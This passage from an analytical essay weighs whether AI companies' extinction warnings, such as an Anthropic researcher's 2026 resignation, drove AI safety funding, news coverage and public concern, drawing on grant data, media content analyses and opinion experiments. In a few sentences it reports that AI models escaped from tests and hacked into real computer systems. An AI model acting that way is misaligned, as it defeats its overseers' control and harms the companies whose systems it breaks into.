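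Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Dario Amodei then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

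*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read and understood the warning was surely much smaller.

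These counts also help separate the company's role from Coxon's. Well over half of the views seem to have come on the first night, probably before Amodei replied. Neither his agreement nor Hubinger's created the audience, though Amodei's made the warning harder to dismiss and Hubinger's gave reporters a number to quote.

The comparison with Leike also points to a common cause. Both men left a leading company over safety, and Leike was far more senior. But Coxon mentioned extinction, and he spoke after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within roughly a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and hacked into real computer systems. Huamani's report describes the stir this caused, and both companies paused some of their evaluations. People who had just read about AI agents hacking real companies had a reason to listen to Coxon that Leike's audience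 lacked in 2024.

Attention spread well beyond technology reporters. *TIME* put the story on its cover, and its cover article, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), described growing alarm within the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's school when AI insiders' warnings on social media made her stop. Her reaction fits the first half of the speech route that critics describe, in which warnings alarm the public, but the second half requires people like her to donate.

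### Where the money went that autumn

Funders announced several large sums within weeks of Coxon's resignation, so a chart of announcement dates would make it look as if the resignation had prompted the funding.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind on 9 September, the day after his posts. The project invites founders to start new AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. An organisation with 217 staff would have started designing a programme of that size before the posts appeared.

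On 30 September the Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations for about $64 million, up from $35 million in 2025. But applications had closed on 22 April. Tallinn's part, $34.1 million, almost equals the 2025 total, so nearly the whole increase comes from the $29 million that Dustin Moskovitz added. The total was far above the $14 million to $28 million the fund had expected to recommend, so the two funders could in theory have decided on some of the extra money in September. That seems unlikely, because on 9 September the head of the company that runs the process was already apologising in the past tense for its delays and confusion.

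The increase in Lightcone Commons' expected funding is harder to explain. When Oliver Habryka announced it in July, he expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. By 12 October one of its evaluators expected about $50 million, and by November the figure on its website was $45 million. In the meantime, there was more news of AI break-ins, Coxon resigned and Anthropic's listing drew nearer. Each of these could have made donors more willing to give, but a single large donation could also account for the whole increase.

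Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, announced a $5 million fund for safety research on 15 September, a week after Coxon's posts, when AI safety was the biggest story in technology. Because of this timing, and because a company can approve $5 million quickly, the fund is more likely than Project Tailwind to have been a response to publicity. The fund is also part of the wealth route because the money comes from a company's budget, so news coverage may affect how much companies give as well as how much the public gives.

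Political money moved faster than grants. Curi (2026) reported the trend in mid-October in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter. This spending group opposes AI regulation and began with more than $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after complaints from OpenAI staff. The safety group Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and another, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

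Some of the safety money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who could learn what their models could do without news coverage. Hashim and Irwin, whose publication Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, attribute the donations to the rogue AI incidents and the public's wish for regulation. Their account is plausible, and it does not give Coxon a special role. Campaign donations do not pay for alignment research, so they are weak evidence about the community's research budget, but they show that donors can react within weeks when they face an election deadline.

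Donations were also likely to increase whether or not anyone resigned. On 4 September, four days before Coxon's posts, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, forecast a surge in donations that depended on two stock market listings. Any estimate of the headlines' effect on giving in 2027 will have to subtract that expected growth.

### What ordinary people give

AI companies' public warnings should affect small donors most, because few small donors own shares in these companies or know anyone who works at one.

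Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing, was open to any donor. Longview reported that 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That was about 2.5% of the total Longview directed to AI safety. Matching Coefficient's $409 million would have required nearly 600,000 donors giving the same average amount. The fund made six grants that year to groups working on AI policy, the evaluation of AI models and related risks.

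Even platforms that look popular depend on larger backers. Roughly $7 million had passed through Manifund in 2026 by November, and $2.8 million of it seems to have come from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors.

Campaign groups should be the best test of whether donations follow headlines, since they talk to the public and say openly that they want to stop or slow AI. PauseAI appealed for donations in 2026, saying its money would run out in October. Coxon resigned shortly before then, so PauseAI should have benefited if headlines reliably produced donations. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI appears to have published what it raised that autumn. But on 25 November, eleven weeks after the resignation, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest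 of the field, and thought they needed money within weeks.

Gates, who used to run a grassroots group and was asking readers to donate, had reason to describe the need as urgent. Moving money also takes time, according to the post. Donations may therefore still arrive, but the evidence so far rules out that the groups received enough by late November to end their money troubles.

The groups' funding also differs in ways that headlines can't explain. ControlAI and PauseAI both started in 2023 and both warn about extinction, yet PauseAI's staff say that ControlAI's budget is about ten times theirs. Since both groups faced the same news, strategy, reputation and access to rich donors are better explanations. Some people who considered giving to PauseAI hesitated because it does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most powerful models. Others disliked the personal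 attacks by the head of PauseAI US, a separate organisation. One potential donor considered such groups because he expected AI company employees to become wealthy, and he wanted to support work that would not soon receive a lot of Anthropic money.

Frightened people may give time or a signature instead of money. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported millions of supporters a week after Coxon's posts. If 1% of one million supporters had given $100 each, campaign groups would have received $1 million, which would matter a great deal to PauseAI but barely change the field's total funding. PauseAI has gained volunteers too. One software developer left his job in March 2026 to work for it unpaid. Podcasts and a recorded talk by Connor Leahy, a longtime safety campaigner, had persuaded him without a warning from an AI company.

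Concern about AI produces little money partly because people tell pollsters they are worried about many things they would never pay to prevent. AP-NORC's poll of 8 October 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the issue is not yet extremely important to most of the people who think AI is developing too fast. When a PauseAI volunteer in Australia had his first meeting with a politician's staff, they told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

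### Did extinction draw attention from present harms?

If the distraction claim is right, interest in present harms should fall when interest in extinction risk rises. The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cited tested this using five lines of evidence from the months around the pause letter and the extinction statement.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, focused more on existential risk, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to it.

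**Searches.** The author used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in fourteen other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Most of the estimates were too close to zero to tell whether there was an effect.

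Critics who focus on present harms, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, kept gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

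People sometimes argue that fear of climate catastrophe does not draw attention away from littering or overfishing, so fear of AI catastrophe need not draw attention away from AI's present harms. One author doubted the comparison because very few environmentalists care only about present damage.

The author concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, and disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction. Four of the fourteen search estimates were clearly different from zero, two in each direction, and searches for "AI ethics" were one of the two that fell. The method also assumes that only general interest in AI moves both kinds of search at once. A televised hearing that covered both bias and extinction would break that assumption and could hide a real distraction effect. The funding evidence is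 stronger because it records what foundations promised, although Ford may have begun planning its grants before the spring.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its measures on bias and its safety-testing rules. The autumn of 2026 is a harder test than 2023 because extinction was a much bigger story. In a single week that October, according to Hashim and Irwin, a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time and ordered a report on the dangers of advanced AI, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children. Different officials handled the two problems, so neither had to wait for the other. One week cannot settle whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms, but these events don't fit a strong distraction effect.

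PauseAI's membership suggests that the two kinds of worry may even reinforce each other. A director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of new members care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

### Which explanation fits which change

The speech route best fits the changes in attention, namely the views, the signatures and the frightened parents of September 2026. But an employee who had just denounced the AI companies also contributed to those changes, as did the break-ins that made his warning believable. The speech route may also help explain Mercor's fund and some of the campaign donations.

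Individual donors' decisions and fortunes explain the biggest changes in funding. Bankman-Fried's bankruptcy removed a major funder, and Moskovitz's arrival nearly doubled the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Share prices are a weaker explanation for any change up to November 2026, because most Anthropic employees could not yet sell their shares. Rising prices may still have made early investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn feel able to give more.

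The growth of Longview and Lightcone Commons fits every explanation, as does Jan Beckers's €50 million commitment six days after Coxon resigned. More data of the same kind would not help much in telling the explanations apart, because AI progress, alarming news and the value of AI companies have all been rising together.

A crash in AI companies' share prices would better separate the wealth route from the speech route. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. If share prices collapsed while the warnings continued, donations would fall under the wealth route but hold up under the speech route. The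 test would work only if something other than AI itself caused the crash, such as a financial crisis. If AI had stopped improving, donations might fall either because donors had less money or because they had less to fear.

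## Studies of news coverage: who is quoted and which risks are reported

The first two steps in the critics' argument are that AI companies shape what the public hears about AI, and that the coverage draws attention to catastrophe in particular. Researchers can test parts of both by counting articles, and their counts suggest that company staff feature heavily in AI news but existential risk takes up little of it. In a sample of articles from 27 countries that ends in October 2024, about 7% of those reporting some harm from AI mentioned existential risk.

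### How content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, collect articles that match a search, and write a codebook defining each category. People or a language model then sort ("code") the articles, and the researchers check how reliable the sorting was.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, applied this method to English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched a worldwide news database for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "deepfake", which returned about 1.2 million links. They then dropped corporate blogs, other sites that were not national news outlets, and outlets without a usable rating for political bias, which left 163,314 links. Their software could retrieve only 42,853 of those articles, mostly because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. They used GPT-4o, an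 OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise each harm in a sentence. The model found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles.

Two of the researchers separately sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand and measured their agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the coders disagreed, and Dₑ is how much they would have disagreed if they had sorted at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two researchers reached 0.97.

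They then had GPT-4o sort the same harms. Its recall for existential risk was 0.95, meaning that it found about 36 of the 38 harms the researchers had classed as existential. Its precision was 0.75, meaning that about 12 of the 48 harms it classed as existential were wrong. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the published figure of 7.24% should be nearer to 5.7% (7.24 × 0.75 / 0.95). This correction is rough because the test used single harms and the published figure counts articles.

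Some of the errors may come from a mistake in the model's instructions. The definition of "existential threats" printed in the paper describes unequal access to AI and seems to be a copy of the entry on ethics. The model still found nearly every real case, presumably because the label was clear enough without the definition.

Hohenwalde, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also found that language models need their own instructions. In *ChatGPT's potential for quantitative content analysis*, they asked ChatGPT to sort the people named in German news into social groups. A codebook written for human coders was not enough, so they combined a program that finds names with a prompt designed for the model.

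### How much coverage concerns existential risk

The percentages below are based on the 16,312 articles that reported a harm. They add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, fake news, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
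| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abuse material, sexual deepfakes, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

The existential share comes to roughly 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the AI articles in the collection, so AI companies' warnings of extinction could have prompted at most that fraction of the coverage. Allaham and colleagues concluded that news outlets cared more about harms already happening than about what public figures said about superintelligence.

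The exact share depends on how the researchers defined their categories. They classified a chatbot explaining how to build a biological weapon as a content safety issue, although many people in the alignment community would call that a catastrophic risk.

The figures give the distraction claim only limited support. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, each almost twice the share for existential risk. Environmental harm, which Emily Bender lists among the neglected subjects, received about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. But reporters might have given it little coverage even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

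The bigger problem is that the collection, which covers the pause letter and the extinction statement, stops almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The existential share was very probably higher in September 2026, when the subject reached the cover of *TIME*. An average over 34 months also hides short peaks, and there was probably one in the spring of 2023.

Paywalls could also have biased the sample, since paid newspapers may cover AI differently from free ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, makes this less of a worry. It found that their coverage was cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

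### Regional and political differences

Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the harm articles from Europe and the Middle East and in 6.7% of those from North America. Africa had the lowest share. If company publicity were the main reason for these stories, North America would probably have the highest share, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Over two thirds of the European articles were British, and Britain's government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, so politicians may have caused some of the difference. The sample is too limited to support many more conclusions, because it contains only English-language articles and none from Latin America.

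Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 6.8% for outlets with a left-wing bias. In Australia and New Zealand, the figure for right-wing outlets was 23.1%, but the sample included very few articles from those outlets.

The same researchers looked more closely at politics in a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers 12,385 articles from six countries about AI harms and uses seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. That category also includes unreliable chatbots, so the 20.0% is not the share of articles about AI catastrophe. Within this category, left-wing outlets complained that people could easily get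 past ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind.

The label "discrimination and toxicity" can also mislead, because it covers different concerns. The category came up in 36.1% of the right-wing American articles and 24.9% of the left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets often objected to bias against conservatives, such as an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected Black applicants and on a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error.

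Coverage also differed widely between countries, with socioeconomic and environmental harms appearing in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The companion study is not an independent check on the first, because both used the same news database and covered the same period.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether North American newspapers are unusually wary of AI. They had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included words such as "risk", "privacy" or "fairness". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. After Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally more negative tone of North American news,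 the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

The adjustment may go too far. The models were prompted to judge how each story represented AI, so if a story was negative because AI seemed dangerous, the adjustment would explain away part of its caution. The comparison with 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI is more persuasive. In North America the models rated 40.8% of those as negative, against 33.1% of the articles about AI. American and Canadian reporters are gloomy, but they do not seem gloomier about AI than about other subjects. The caution found in the coverage is also mostly about ordinary concerns like privacy, so it does not measure how much the newspapers wrote about extinction.

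### Whom reporters quote

The best-known count of sources is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a December 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen that examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. The sample was 760 articles, according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry, including running shoes and sex robots. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the sample.

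In a study of UK media coverage of artificial intelligence, a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The study's summary in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the figure as a third of articles, but the Institute's later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a third of unique sources. Writers often repeat the figure without saying which measure they mean.

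Later studies disagree about how far companies dominate.

For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. They counted 1,247 quoted speakers, of whom 30.1% came from businesses and 29.8% from science. Elon Musk and Sam Altman together made up about 5%. The published version, *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (2026), cites a 2019 study by Chuan and colleagues, who found business sources in 64.7% of 399 American newspaper articles.

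Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the *New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. She also noticed that it called company insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

| Coverage | What the researchers counted | From companies | From research |
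|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, published 2018 | Sources | 33% | Just over half the companies' share |
| American newspapers, published 2019 | Articles with such a source | 64.7% | 29.1% |
| Ten German newspapers, 2022–24 | Speakers quoted | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| *New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |

The studies disagree partly because they define a company differently. The German figure includes any business, such as a firm that uses ChatGPT in its office. From July to September 2023, just over half of the businesspeople in the German study spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it. Only about 19% of all speakers in the study were AI developers from AI or software companies. The *New York Times* has many technology reporters who cover companies, and Barakat's sample included a story about a lawsuit by Musk's social network, so a high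 share of company sources is not surprising there.

Coders can also undercount industry influence if, for example, they record only the university of a professor who also works at Google. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) therefore looked up the industry affiliations of prominent AI scholars before counting how often they appeared in the news.

### Who speaks in stories about catastrophe

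These counts cover AI news in general, and none of them separately measures who is quoted in stories about extinction. Critics who cite the 2018 factsheet as proof that companies control the debate about catastrophe are generalizing from a sample that included many stories about product launches.

Three findings bear more directly on the question. The first comes from *German News Coverage of Communicative AI* (Bruns, 2026), a study of about 3,800 articles in 13 German newspapers. A language model coded the articles after people had coded 460 of them. The study found that people from industry tended to appear in articles about progress, while politicians and scientists more often appeared in articles about risk. *Disappointment or hype?* similarly found a more positive tone where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. In ordinary news, then, company sources tend to appear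 in positive coverage of AI. This agrees with Serazio's finding that AI commercials are reassuring.

The third finding suggests the opposite. Early in the debate, the German newspapers studied by Lüders and colleagues mostly quoted people who used ChatGPT or worried about its effect on them. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, AI developers rose to 35.1% of speakers and people making ethical judgements to 18.3%, while users fell to 15.3%. Reporters quoted developers more when the danger of AI became a big story. But a nonprofit had written the letter, and the developers may have been dismissing its warning. The researchers did not record whether each speaker supported or opposed a pause.

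Companies therefore seem to dominate coverage of AI catastrophe less than they dominate AI coverage in general, though this is an inference from studies that measured something else. A few warnings from executives could still be very prominent. Dario Amodei's essays, for example, would barely change a year's count of industry quotations.

### The "AI panic" critique

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher David Sacks relied on, accuses the press of spreading panic about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she writes that the panic has been far more extreme than the backlash against social media, the subject of her earlier book. When she asked prominent AI journalists why, one of them, Hutson, said that people associate AI with existential risk, which they don't do with every transformative technology.

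In June 2023 a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a newspaper database for AI and "existential risk" and found over 2,000 articles. Without the total number of articles about AI, this count doesn't show what share of AI coverage mentioned existential risk.

Apocalyptic stories do not dominate news coverage in the studies that have measured their share. The 7% figure includes articles that mention extinction only to dismiss it, so the share that could alarm readers is even smaller. Nielsen (2024), one of the researchers behind the 2018 factsheet, accepts that there is "plenty of sensationalist coverage" of killer robots and existential risks. But he thinks reporters more typically fail by taking industry's claims about its technology at face value.

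But Weiss-Blatt's complaint is partly about intensity, which counts of topics don't measure. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such a comparison could alarm readers even in an article mainly about regulation.

Reporters were also writing about the danger before AI companies' recent warnings. Fast and Horvitz (2017), cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), analyzed thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI. When they published the analysis, OpenAI was a small nonprofit and Anthropic did not exist.

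### What caused a story, and who read it

Counting who is quoted in a news story is a poor way to tell whether an AI company caused the story. A researcher would reasonably count the chief executives who signed the extinction statement as company voices, although a nonprofit wrote it. A reporter can also base an article on a company's system card but quote only a worried professor, and the count would then miss the company's role.

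Coxon would be hard to classify under any codebook. Lüders and colleagues did not count people who offer only inside information, including whistleblowers, as experts. Under that rule, whether Coxon counted as an expert could depend on which of his sentences a newspaper printed.

The 2018 factsheet recorded each article's topic as well as who spoke in it, so it could trace most coverage to industry products and announcements. Nobody has done the same for stories about catastrophe. Researchers could list the dates of warnings from companies, nonprofits and governments, and check which ones newspapers followed up within a day or two. They would still have to separate the effect of a warning on coverage from the effect of the event that prompted it. They would also need to note who funds the reporters, since some of the alignment community's donors fund journalism about AI.

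Article counts are even weaker evidence about donors. They give a *TIME* cover story the same weight as a short item on a local news site, and they do not show whether anyone opened either. The 27-country study mostly had to leave out articles behind paywalls. Rich people are probably more likely than most to subscribe to newspapers with paywalls, so the study's figures may be least accurate about what the alignment community's most important donors read.

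## Experiments: how people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe

Counting articles cannot show whether a warning changes the people who read it, but an experiment can, because chance decides who reads what.

Experiments so far suggest that warnings of extinction from AI make people somewhat more worried about extinction but don't reliably make them less worried about AI's present harms. Researchers have barely tested whether it matters who gives the warning. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear an AI company's warning and then measures their donations to AI safety groups.

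### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

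Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second they asked about each separately. In the third they asked all three questions.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with seeing no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this and are conventionally significant below 0.05.

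| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
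| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven figures for immediate harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if the distraction claim were true of readers. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just misses statistical significance but did not reappear in the third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale to a rise of 0.4.

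In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so. This was true even of participants who had read five headlines about extinction.

The control group read nothing, so some of the extra worry about extinction could come from reading any alarming news about AI. That might also explain why worry about immediate harms rose in the first experiment. Participants answered the questions straight after reading the headlines, so the results cannot show whether the worry lasted.

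The experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract readers from present risks, but they do not settle whether the warnings divert budgets or lawmakers' attention. A participant can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both, and a parliament has a limited number of days for debate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

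Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and to judge how powerful AI was. Their answers would help show whether warnings lead to action and whether they work as advertising, but neither result is in the article's main text.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard a much longer warning than five headlines. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

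In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven bands and a move from the 40–60% band to the next one up counts as a jump of 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

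There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the case for extinction may have felt pressure to agree with it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and its median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares was evaluating his own talk, though he and Kestin did publish an unfavorable result. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

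The effect shrank as familiarity with the subject grew.

| Had heard about AI existential risk before | People | Moved up | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

The groups are small, but the pattern is consistent with people learning less from arguments they already know. That makes the critics' claim harder to support, because Jaan Tallinn and the staff of Coefficient Giving have known these arguments for a decade or more. If they respond like the well-informed part of this audience, another public warning will hardly change their estimates, although it might still affect how urgently they give.

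*Effective AI Outreach* reported larger figures from an even shorter intervention. Wilson showed 100 people about three minutes of material on catastrophic AI risk, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. But these are participants' own accounts of how their views changed, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

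### Do warnings of extinction lead to action?

Many people who work on AI safety now doubt that extinction is the right thing to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use several kinds of evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to argue that messages about extinction fail to mobilise the public and that messages about nearer harms do better. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious reason to downplay it.

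| Claim | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers remote from their own lives | Psychological research, mostly on other subjects |
| 57% of people worry about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships | Poll of about 10,000 people in five countries, June 2025 |
| The pause letter and the extinction statement produced few searches for "AI extinction" | Internet search data |
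| Messages about jobs and children are the most motivating, and those about extinction the least | Message test with 1,063 Americans, October 2025 |

The psychology is plausible but proves little by itself. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was also about mass death, yet it affected both public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. They may be right, but that would mean a frightening subject can mobilise people once they have seen a real example.

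Only the message test comes close to an experiment. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Extinction ranked last among the six themes overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method ranks messages against each other. Every respondent saw a mixture of messages, there was no control group that saw none, and nobody was asked to act afterwards. A message could therefore rank last and still persuade people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and a single message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, so a theme does not fail just because it is catastrophic.

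Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a trial with a stronger design. The lab had earlier complained in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that virtually no research existed on mobilising people around AI governance. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the lab's preregistered, randomised trial, run in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

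More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But the post does not break the signatures down by the text people were assigned, so the index scores do not show that environmental harms produced seven times as many signatures as extinction. The lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, because the lab could not control which emotions people felt.

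Extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, so it is fairly likely that extinction mobilises the general public less than other AI harms do, or at least did before the AI break-ins of summer 2026. Better writing might narrow the gap. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested short stories on members of the public and found that vivid ones seemed to raise concern, particularly when they put a human face on the danger.

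This weakens the critics' claim about ordinary donors, but much less so about rich ones, because a message that fails to move most people can still raise a large sum if it moves one billionaire. Trippenbach and colleagues remark in a footnote that people in the AI safety community, themselves included, were "all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They consider that community unusual, and the field's main donors may be unusual in the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that safety advocates turned to popular online video only recently.

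### Does it matter who gives the warning?

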